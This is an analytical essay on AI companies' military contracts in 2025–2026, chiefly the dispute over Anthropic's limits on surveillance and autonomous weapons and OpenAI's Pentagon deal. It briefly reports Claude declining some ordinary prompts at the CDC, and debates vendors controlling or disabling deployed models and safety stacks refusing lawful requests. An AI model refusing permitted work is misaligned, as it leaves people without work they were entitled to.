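However, Israel had little to threaten Microsoft with. Shehadi (2026) reported on a $125 million contract from 2024 in *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza war*. Even if the full amount fell in a single year, it would be about 0.04% of the $331.8 billion in revenue that AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* gives for Microsoft's 2026 fiscal year. Israel could take its business elsewhere or make life difficult for Microsoft's research center there, but it could not threaten to make the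 American defense industry stop using Microsoft's products, as the Pentagon can with a US supplier. Storage is also easier to replace than a frontier model on a classified network, so Unit 8200 had less reason to fight over it.

Microsoft's dealings with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) would be a closer test of how it applies the same rule at home. The shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026) cites press reports that ICE uses Microsoft's cloud in its immigration crackdown, and says that Microsoft employees have filed internal ethics reports about it. Microsoft has said it does not believe ICE is using its cloud for mass surveillance. That may be correct, and Microsoft may not be holding Washington to a looser standard. But the company gave a similar assurance about Israel in May 2025, and its policy of not looking at customers' content limits what it can check in either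 case.

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks technology companies can usefully restrain surveillance when courts and internal watchdogs defer to security agencies. He also warns that if cut-offs become common, agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He suggests as one remedy that US lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions. An American company that wanted to refuse a foreign military might then have to persuade the US government first.

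## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2025 to 2026

In the fall of 2025, soon after Microsoft cut off services to Unit 8200, Anthropic began negotiating with the Pentagon, which could harm it far more than Israel could harm Microsoft. The Pentagon also had more at stake than Unit 8200 because it had been building Claude into classified work for over a year.

### Claude on classified networks

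Anthropic says it has supported the US military since June 2024. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it calls itself the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. The fullest public account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, through its partners' platforms. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

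The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that the policy was purely contractual, although Fortune had described those two limits as partly technical. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its rules, so it would probably not have known if an official broke them.

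For about two years the limits caused no recorded trouble. The government later raised only one complaint about Claude's performance in that period, which was that Claude had declined some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

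The dispute began when the department wanted to use Claude more widely. In fall 2025 it discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and it told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Emil Michael's complaint in November 2026 about bans on battlefield management and weapons development is therefore hard to reconcile with the restrictions Anthropic was insisting on when the talks failed.

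Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, in a strategy memo that called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He also wanted the military to have vendors' newest models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that do not reliably do what people intend. One of the memo's seven lead projects would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth was willing to accept more technical risk than Anthropic was, but he did not call for weapons without human control or for mass domestic surveillance.

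Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses. On January 15 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it preferred another vendor. Lin describes the private exchanges as consistently respectful.

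Both sides were blunter in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and news coverage connected his remark to the talks with Anthropic. Amodei and Michael both worried in their emails about the "noise" in the press.

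### Venezuela and the alleged veto

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Semafor reported that the military used Claude in the operation, as did an Al Jazeera account relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

In a memo dated March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations", although the contract clearly permitted that use. He later explained in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the department with operational software. Amodei, however, had said publicly that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

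Both men could be right, because someone can ask about a use without objecting to it. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and before the department imposed any penalty, Amodei told it that the company had no objection. Lin does not name the operation, though the raid in Venezuela fits the timing.

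Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He cited a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits. But if Michael remembers the meeting correctly, Anthropic made a mistake. It probably meant the exception as a concession, but having to wait for a company's answer during an operation is harder for commanders to plan around than a flat ban.

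### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

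Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

The department sent revised terms, but Anthropic said they made virtually no progress on either use, according to the investors' website Finviz. On February 26 Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request.

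At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted his order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the designation. He also declared that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic had to keep serving the department for up to six months. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, this ban would cut Anthropic off from a chip supplier it needed to survive.

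The same day, Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a broad ban and that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

### The designation and the leaked message

The department produced its formal justification after Hegseth's announcement. Michael's four-page memo of March 2 contained the government's entire written rationale, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael nonetheless emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day.

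The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Also on March 4, The Information, a technology news site, published a message Amodei had sent his staff on February 27. In it, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "straight up lies". He also wrote that the government disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. On March 5, he apologized for the tone, wrote that the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and denied that Anthropic had leaked it. He kept the two limits and offered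 to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

The leak is very unlikely to have caused the designation. Hegseth signed the determination a day before the article appeared, and Lin found no sign that officials knew of the message by then. The leak may have damaged the talks Michael had thought were nearly finished, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The department did not go back to Anthropic. In June, Hegseth posted that the department had kicked the company out "forever" (Fortune, 2026). By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

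### The case for the two limits

Amodei's argument about weapons mainly concerns reliability. He supports partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, and thinks fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defense. He objects to letting current frontier models choose and attack targets without human involvement, because they make too many mistakes and lack the judgment of trained soldiers. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

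The Pentagon can reply that testing weapons is part of its job. Before it approves a new Claude model, the department and the cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. If Claude is not good enough to control a weapon, the military can decide not to use it that way without a vendor's contract forbidding it. This reply is fair if the tests resemble combat and officials have time to act on the results. Hegseth's 30-day target and his tolerance for "imperfect alignment" give some reason to doubt this.

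Amodei's main reason for excluding fully autonomous weapons would also disappear if a later model proved reliable enough. He refused to change his position under threat, but by his own reasoning he should change it if there is evidence of such reliability.

His objection to surveillance would still apply if the models were better. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine those scattered records into a picture of almost anyone's life. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it had used such purchased data. Five of its investigations in a 30-month period had involved warrantless searches of Americans' phone locations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

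Five investigations do not amount to mass surveillance, but the number may have stayed low partly because analysts had limited time, and AI greatly reduces the time such work takes. The same article cites Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, who writes that East Germany's secret police kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them. A promise to do only what is lawful therefore protects people less as models improve, unless the law changes too.

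An obvious objection is that Congress writes surveillance law, so a company that thinks the law is out of date should lobby Congress. Amodei conceded that some of this surveillance may be legal now. Anthropic can answer that it was declining to supply a tool, not forbidding the government to act. That answer is convincing only if the government can get a similar tool elsewhere, in which case the limit does little to protect the public. The public is protected most when Claude has no close substitute, which is also when the government has the most reason to resent the limit.

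Anthropic also defended the limits as commitments. It told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If a company gives up a safety promise as soon as a large customer threatens it, people have little reason to believe its other promises. Holding out, even when that seriously hurts the company, makes those promises more believable. Seventeen former national security officials made the related argument in an October 2026 brief that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. However, this credibility mostly benefits Anthropic and does not help an American whose data the Pentagon analyzes with another company's model.

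The last argument is that yielding would have set a precedent. Officials would have learned that threatening a designation gets results, and they could have tried it on the next clause they disliked, or the next company. But refusing set a precedent too, since every other vendor saw what happened. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". A vendor might reasonably decide to give in early. Much depends on how the courts finally rule and how badly the penalty hurt Anthropic.

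### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". People who dislike this administration can still find this persuasive, because voters can replace a president, Congress can change the law or cut off money, and courts can review what the government does. If each vendor adds its own limits, the military must follow rules that vary by product and that no legislature has debated. Another company might exclude uses that Anthropic's supporters think essential, such as defending a particular ally.

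Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees that the department makes military decisions, and he describes the two limits as covering "high-level usage areas" rather than operations. The boundary is less clear in practice, because somebody has to decide whether a given search amounts to "mass" surveillance, or whether a drone that a soldier can call back is "fully" autonomous. If the contract lets the vendor argue about such cases, the vendor gets some say in operations, even if it doesn't want any.

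But a government's right to decide what is lawful does not oblige a company to sell whatever is lawful. Some defenders of the designation accept this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, grants that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business". Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department is free to choose its vendor. Both would therefore let the Pentagon insist on its clause and let Anthropic refuse to sell, but they disagree about what the Pentagon may do to a vendor that refuses.

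The democratic argument is also weaker for secret programs, because voters cannot judge surveillance they do not know about, and officials inside the executive branch often decide whether it is legal. That is a good reason to want limits from outside the Pentagon, but a private contract is a poor place for them because the public usually can't see the contract either.

The Pentagon's other argument is about dependability. Thayer describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael went further in his memo, warning that Anthropic might "disable" Claude or alter its behavior during a war, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party.

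The government backed away from the technical part of this warning and conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other company's black-box model. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment.

A weaker version of the worry remains because Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model but can train its replacement, and Hegseth wants replacements quickly. With each new model, the company could change how Claude behaves or stop supplying it. The appeals court that upheld one of the designations relied partly on Anthropic's control over training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The department could test the new model and keep the old one if it disliked the result, but it would gradually fall behind.

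Every AI vendor has this power, so the government had to argue that Anthropic was especially likely to use it. The company's record gives little support for that claim. It had worked with the military for about two years without sabotaging anything, and it offered an orderly handover. But it had also shown that it would lose a major customer rather than drop a contract clause. A commander could reasonably worry about that, even while trusting the company not to tamper with the software.

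### Two uses the Pentagon said it did not want

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the exclusions had not affected a single government mission, yet neither side would give way.

By accepting two harmless exclusions, the Pentagon could have encouraged every other vendor to ask for its own. Officials may also have worried about borderline cases or wanted to keep their options open. Anthropic had reason to worry that current officials could not bind their successors, and that a clause it gave up would be hard to get back.

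The Pentagon's assurance supports both arguments. If it never uses Claude in these ways, the exclusions won't restrict its operations, and removing them won't harm the public. The dispute is about who bears the risk that a later official changes course. If the contract contains the exclusions, that official would have to renegotiate or find another model, whereas under "all lawful uses" the public would have to rely on the law.

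Anthropic's case is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. The military has its own reasons not to field a weapon that picks the wrong targets, since it could endanger its own soldiers. It has no comparable reason to avoid buying and analyzing data about civilians, and according to Amodei, the law does not prevent it from doing so.

### Why the dispute escalated

Anthropic's refusal, the public quarrel and the government's choice of penalty were separate factors, but Michael mixes them together in his memo. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again when it sought an "approval role", and further as the company grew "increasingly hostile" in the press.

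Hegseth told Amodei in private on February 24 that he would punish Anthropic if it did not accept the terms. In April a panel of the appeals court named the refusal as the impetus for the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But the department had worked under the same two limits since 2024, and it changed its own demand in 2025.

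Lin gave more weight to the public quarrel and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them. Hegseth's post came the day after Amodei's public statement and attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the talks reached the press. Michael also kept negotiating after the announcement, which would be odd if he thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

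The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Hegseth's private threat partly supports this, because he tied it to the contract terms and did not ask Amodei to stop talking, but the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation in September. The publicity probably made the government's response harsher, but two courts that considered much the same events disagreed about its role. Anthropic was also not the only side that went public.

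The choice of penalty is easier to judge. The department could have stopped buying from Anthropic, as it would with any unwanted supplier. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, notes that it used a rarely invoked statute instead of the ordinary procurement channels. Hegseth announced the penalty before Michael had written the memo to justify it. Lin found nothing in the record about what milder measures the department had considered.

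The department's contractors also used Claude in military systems, so canceling its own contracts would not solve the whole problem. It could have addressed that use with a rule about those systems. Hegseth's announcement instead covered all commercial dealings between Anthropic and the military's suppliers, which drew in companies that had no part in the dispute.

### What it cost Anthropic

Three Anthropic executives described the damage in court filings in March 2026, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, listed deals that had already suffered:

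- A partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended an expected revenue pipeline of more than $100 million.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- A $15 million contract went on hold.
- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million and cited the "situation" with the Pentagon.

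More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

Anthropic's executives forecast much larger losses. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector business, expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars". Rao's estimate accounted for how likely each customer was to take "a maximal reading" of those actions. Most of the forecast loss therefore came from the wider penalty rather than the loss of the Pentagon as a customer.

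Anthropic had reason to emphasize the danger because it was asking a court for emergency relief. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, so the worst case was never fully tested. Smith's list is firmer evidence than Rao's forecast because it covers events that had already happened, though it also comes from the company.

On February 28 Claude became the top free app on Apple's US chart, ahead of ChatGPT, according to a press report by Barbara Booth. The timing suggests that the dispute with the Pentagon helped. Anthropic's annualized revenue also rose by several billion dollars within weeks, to nearly $20 billion. Free downloads would not explain a rise of that size, and Booth names the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, as one of its fastest-growing products.

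Anthropic told investors about the dispute in the prospectus for its stock market listing, made public on October 26, 2026. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported that government contracts brought in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, but that it warned it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February order and the designation. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also warned of possible "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. It said customers might delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra contractual protections. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of actual losses. But according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic also said in the filing that holding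 to its limits had already cost it revenue.

Anthropic's listing on November 19 still raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, Adevărul reported. The company could withstand the penalty because it earned nearly all its money elsewhere and was growing very fast. A smaller lab that depended on defense contracts might not have survived long enough to argue its case in court.

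## OpenAI signs and asks for the same terms for every lab

Late on February 27, 2026, a few hours after Hegseth said he would have Anthropic designated a security risk, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon could run its models on classified networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed Anthropic's two limits earlier that week. He now said the department had accepted the same limits from OpenAI.

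Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, so they were already revising OpenAI's 2025 award while Anthropic was still negotiating. But Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, writes that the two sides worked out the classified deal in only a few days. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told staff about the talks at a meeting just after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic.

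OpenAI gave two reasons for signing. It wanted the US military to have strong models because potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. It also wanted to calm the dispute between the department and the labs, so it asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that it opposed the designation.

If the deal led to "a de-escalation between the DOW and the industry," Altman wrote, "we will look like geniuses." If it did not, he said, people would keep calling OpenAI rushed and careless. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) explains that other labs had a stake in the fight because it had raised the prospect that the government would nationalize a lab or force one to supply its technology on the government's terms.

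### The argument for collaboration

OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 national security principles that "democratic accountability requires democratic capacity." By this argument, officials, auditors, judges and legislators cannot set sensible rules for AI if they don't understand it, and they learn little about it from labs that keep away from government. Altman also said he was "terrified" of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government," though he said a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance would terrify him too.

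Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, goes further. He told Fortune (2026) that anyone who wants defense companies to be more selective about their customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy," in which executives control foreign policy. By that standard, OpenAI's own red lines would be suspect.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, makes a more hard-headed version of the argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. In the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, Thompson notes that Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons, and argues that a company building something so powerful is building a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson thinks Anthropic was naive to expect the government to tolerate that. He is predicting how states behave, so he can be right even if Anthropic's limits were good. In response to the argument from democracy,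 Wiblin says people may judge the outcome of a process as well as whether the process was proper.

The argument about adversaries is less controversial. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Amnesty International in May that AI's spread makes its use in conflict increasingly unavoidable, so the question is how to limit the harm. Amodei agrees with most of this. On the night of the designation, he said on television that America must defend itself against China and Russia, in remarks that WBUR (2026) replayed. Both companies wanted to supply the military with AI, and the danger from China does not determine which contract terms are right.

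Advocates of collaboration also hope that labs can influence the government from the inside. A lab's cleared staff can see uses that outsiders never hear about and warn officials when a model is not reliable enough, whereas Google gave up any say over Maven when it left. But Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." By his account, the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's technical advice but not its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Technical advice may prevent errors, but it is unlikely to stop a surveillance program that works as intended.

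Finally, the labs and the Pentagon each have information the other needs. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The 2025 contracts allowed the labs to receive test data modeled on military tasks and briefings on operations, threats and the department's plans for AI. In return, the labs would brief the Pentagon on what their models could do, forecast risks and join tabletop exercises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that labs have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. She would rely on independent assessments instead.

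Anthropic's 2025 contract provided for the same exchange of information, so a lab could have that exchange and still keep its limits, at least until the department changed its terms.

### What the agreement permits

OpenAI published extracts from the agreement. It said government rules prevented it from releasing the whole text because the contract covers a classified system.

The extracts begin with the term Anthropic had refused, which allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes," subject to applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company accepted this wording but required the department to name the laws that constrain it.

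Under the weapons clause, the department will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The same condition applies to other high-stakes decisions, so both limits depend on what other rules already require. The clause also cites the January 25, 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09), which requires the department to test such systems rigorously in realistic environments before deploying them.

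On surveillance, the agreement requires the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, an executive order and the department's own directives. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities." It also rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits the military to take part.

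The remaining protections are practical. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, and it says this setup lets it check independently that nobody crosses a red line. It also sends engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. The Intercept found that the contract amendment of February 27 allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight."

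OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms, "as with any contract." It also says it does not expect this to happen.

### The additions of March 2

Critics quickly noticed that the surveillance wording did not mention data bought from brokers, which had also worried Amodei. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that no law stops the government from analyzing such data with AI. OpenAI handled the point badly. Asked whether the Pentagon could get or analyze such data at scale, Mulligan replied that it had "no legal authority to do this." Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought phone location data and argued in an internal memo that it needed no warrant. Over the same weekend, Mulligan conceded that OpenAI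 "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets."

On March 2 OpenAI announced new language that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and again ties the limit to existing law. A second sentence records the department's understanding that this limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including through commercially acquired personal data.

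OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the models without a new agreement. Mulligan named the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). This exclusion does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe it was in the contract (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026). Carson is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could have answered him by publishing the clause. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards, which suggests OpenAI did not regard the exclusion as permanent.

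Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, attributes the amendment to public backlash rather than a formal legal review. The timing supports her, because the amendment came as users were deleting ChatGPT. Uninstalls rose by nearly 300%, according to early reports cited by the digital rights group EFF. Staff were also unhappy, and Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused the company of "window dressing." Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that its attempt to calm things down had "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

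The amendment suggests the Pentagon was willing to bargain over wording. According to an Atlantic report that Nolan cites, Anthropic had asked for similar guarantees on domestic surveillance, and disagreement over them was a main reason its talks collapsed. Three days after that collapse, the department accepted new language from OpenAI on purchased data. Two days later, Michael was also emailing Amodei about new language.

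### How the terms differ from Anthropic's

As written, the two companies' red lines look nearly the same, except that OpenAI has one more, on high-stakes automated decisions. Laperruque (2026) asks in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* why the Pentagon would accept restrictions that it had just treated as an attack on its authority.

Tillipman answers that the two contracts give different parties the power to interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI describes similar limits by citing laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon interprets. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about whether a search is lawful surveillance, the government's reading prevails when the search is run. This removes the vendor's "veto" that Hegseth complained about.

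The companies also describe human control of weapons differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* notes that Anthropic asked for human "oversight," while Altman spoke of human "responsibility for the use of force." An officer can be held responsible after a strike, but oversight implies that a person is involved before it.

OpenAI had the stronger argument about enforcement. Mulligan said that Anthropic had supplied the military with models that had fewer safeguards and had relied mainly on its usage policy to prevent misuse. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its rules supports her account. Anthropic would have struggled to notice a breach. OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic wanted, but it has a better chance of noticing a breach if its safety stack works on classified networks as the company describes.

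### Do the limits add anything to the law?

Many critics think the published clauses prohibit little that was not already illegal. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog who consulted a national security lawyer, explains that the government may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk, but may keep those it picks up "incidentally" while spying on foreigners. The government can also use most of the data it buys however it likes, for example to have an AI model give each citizen a loyalty score.

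The post predates the March 2 additions, which appear to forbid that last example. But the additions cover only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Laperruque cites a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data US Special Operations Command bought in bulk. If 1% of the users were Americans, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million of them without targeting any of them. He also notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The new clause does mention the "use" of purchased data, which supports OpenAI's reading, but as far as outsiders can tell, the contract does not define its main terms.

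The weapons clause is even weaker. It applies where Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," without defining "appropriate." The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the March 2 language a significant improvement in the surveillance terms but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

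OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so later changes cannot loosen the limits. Bullock thought the published text seemed to hold the department to existing interpretations of surveillance law. The reply is hard to reconcile with the extract's terms on weapons, because the 2023 date is attached to the sentence about testing and the sentence about human control has no date.

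OpenAI's cloud-only rule does not exclude all weapons, because a model in a data center could steer a drone over a radio link, much as a remote pilot does. It probably excludes some, because an enemy can jam such a link.

The arrangement then depends on the safety stack, which could block a request that the law allows. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if that happened, which the published extracts leave unclear. Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would not tolerate such refusals for long. Altman hoped that good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them," so he seems to have been relying more on the models' commercial appeal than on a contractual right to refuse.

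In contract papers released in September, Biddle found a clause calling for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates." A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after Biddle contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the department agreed to drop it. If so, the episode supports the argument for working from the inside, since OpenAI negotiated the clause away. It also confirms that the department wanted a model that refused less.

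### What OpenAI could do about a breach

Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argues that OpenAI's only way to force the government to comply is to walk away. Amodei had assumed that Anthropic was free to do that, and had promised an orderly handover, before Hegseth announced the designation. A company that saw this happen may hesitate to end its own contract.

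Termination also comes too late to prevent the misuse that prompts it. Tillipman adds that termination may not work during a war, citing a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

A contractor's remedies also depend on the type of contract. Ordinary federal contractors can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, usually for money and usually long after the event. That act does not cover "other transaction" agreements, in which the parties have only the remedies they negotiate. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's 2025 award was an agreement of this type. The February documents amend that award. OpenAI has not said what remedies it obtained beyond termination.

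OpenAI says it does not depend on contract remedies alone. In the letter to Amnesty, it wrote that where it finds noncompliant activity, it "will work with the Department to remediate." This is a more realistic response to a minor breach than canceling the contract, though it needs the department's cooperation. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said that people at Anthropic seemed to have "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff," because any vendor depends partly on how the Pentagon interprets the contract. He is right that better drafting would not have removed that problem, but clear wording would still help a company, a court or an inspector general show that someone had broken the rule.

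### The July principles

On July 8, OpenAI restated its position in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which introduced principles that also apply to its existing Pentagon work. The company had consulted staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to guide the process. The principles exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability," and uses that evade the law or official oversight.

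The surveillance limit is more detailed than the one in the contract. It names the "analysis" of data as well as its collection, which answers one of Laperruque's questions. It also rules out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits and use them against someone. But it bans only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so it might allow a program that the government has authorized and placed some limits on.

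On weapons, the principles are looser than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which was "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Under the July text, a human need not approve each action as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. Targeting gets "heightened scrutiny" but is not ruled out. Read literally, the principles could allow a weapon that picks its own targets within limits set by a commander. OpenAI says the February restrictions remain in the contract and are consistent with the principles. This claim is easiest to believe if the February red line was always narrower than it sounded, as the wording of the contract suggests.

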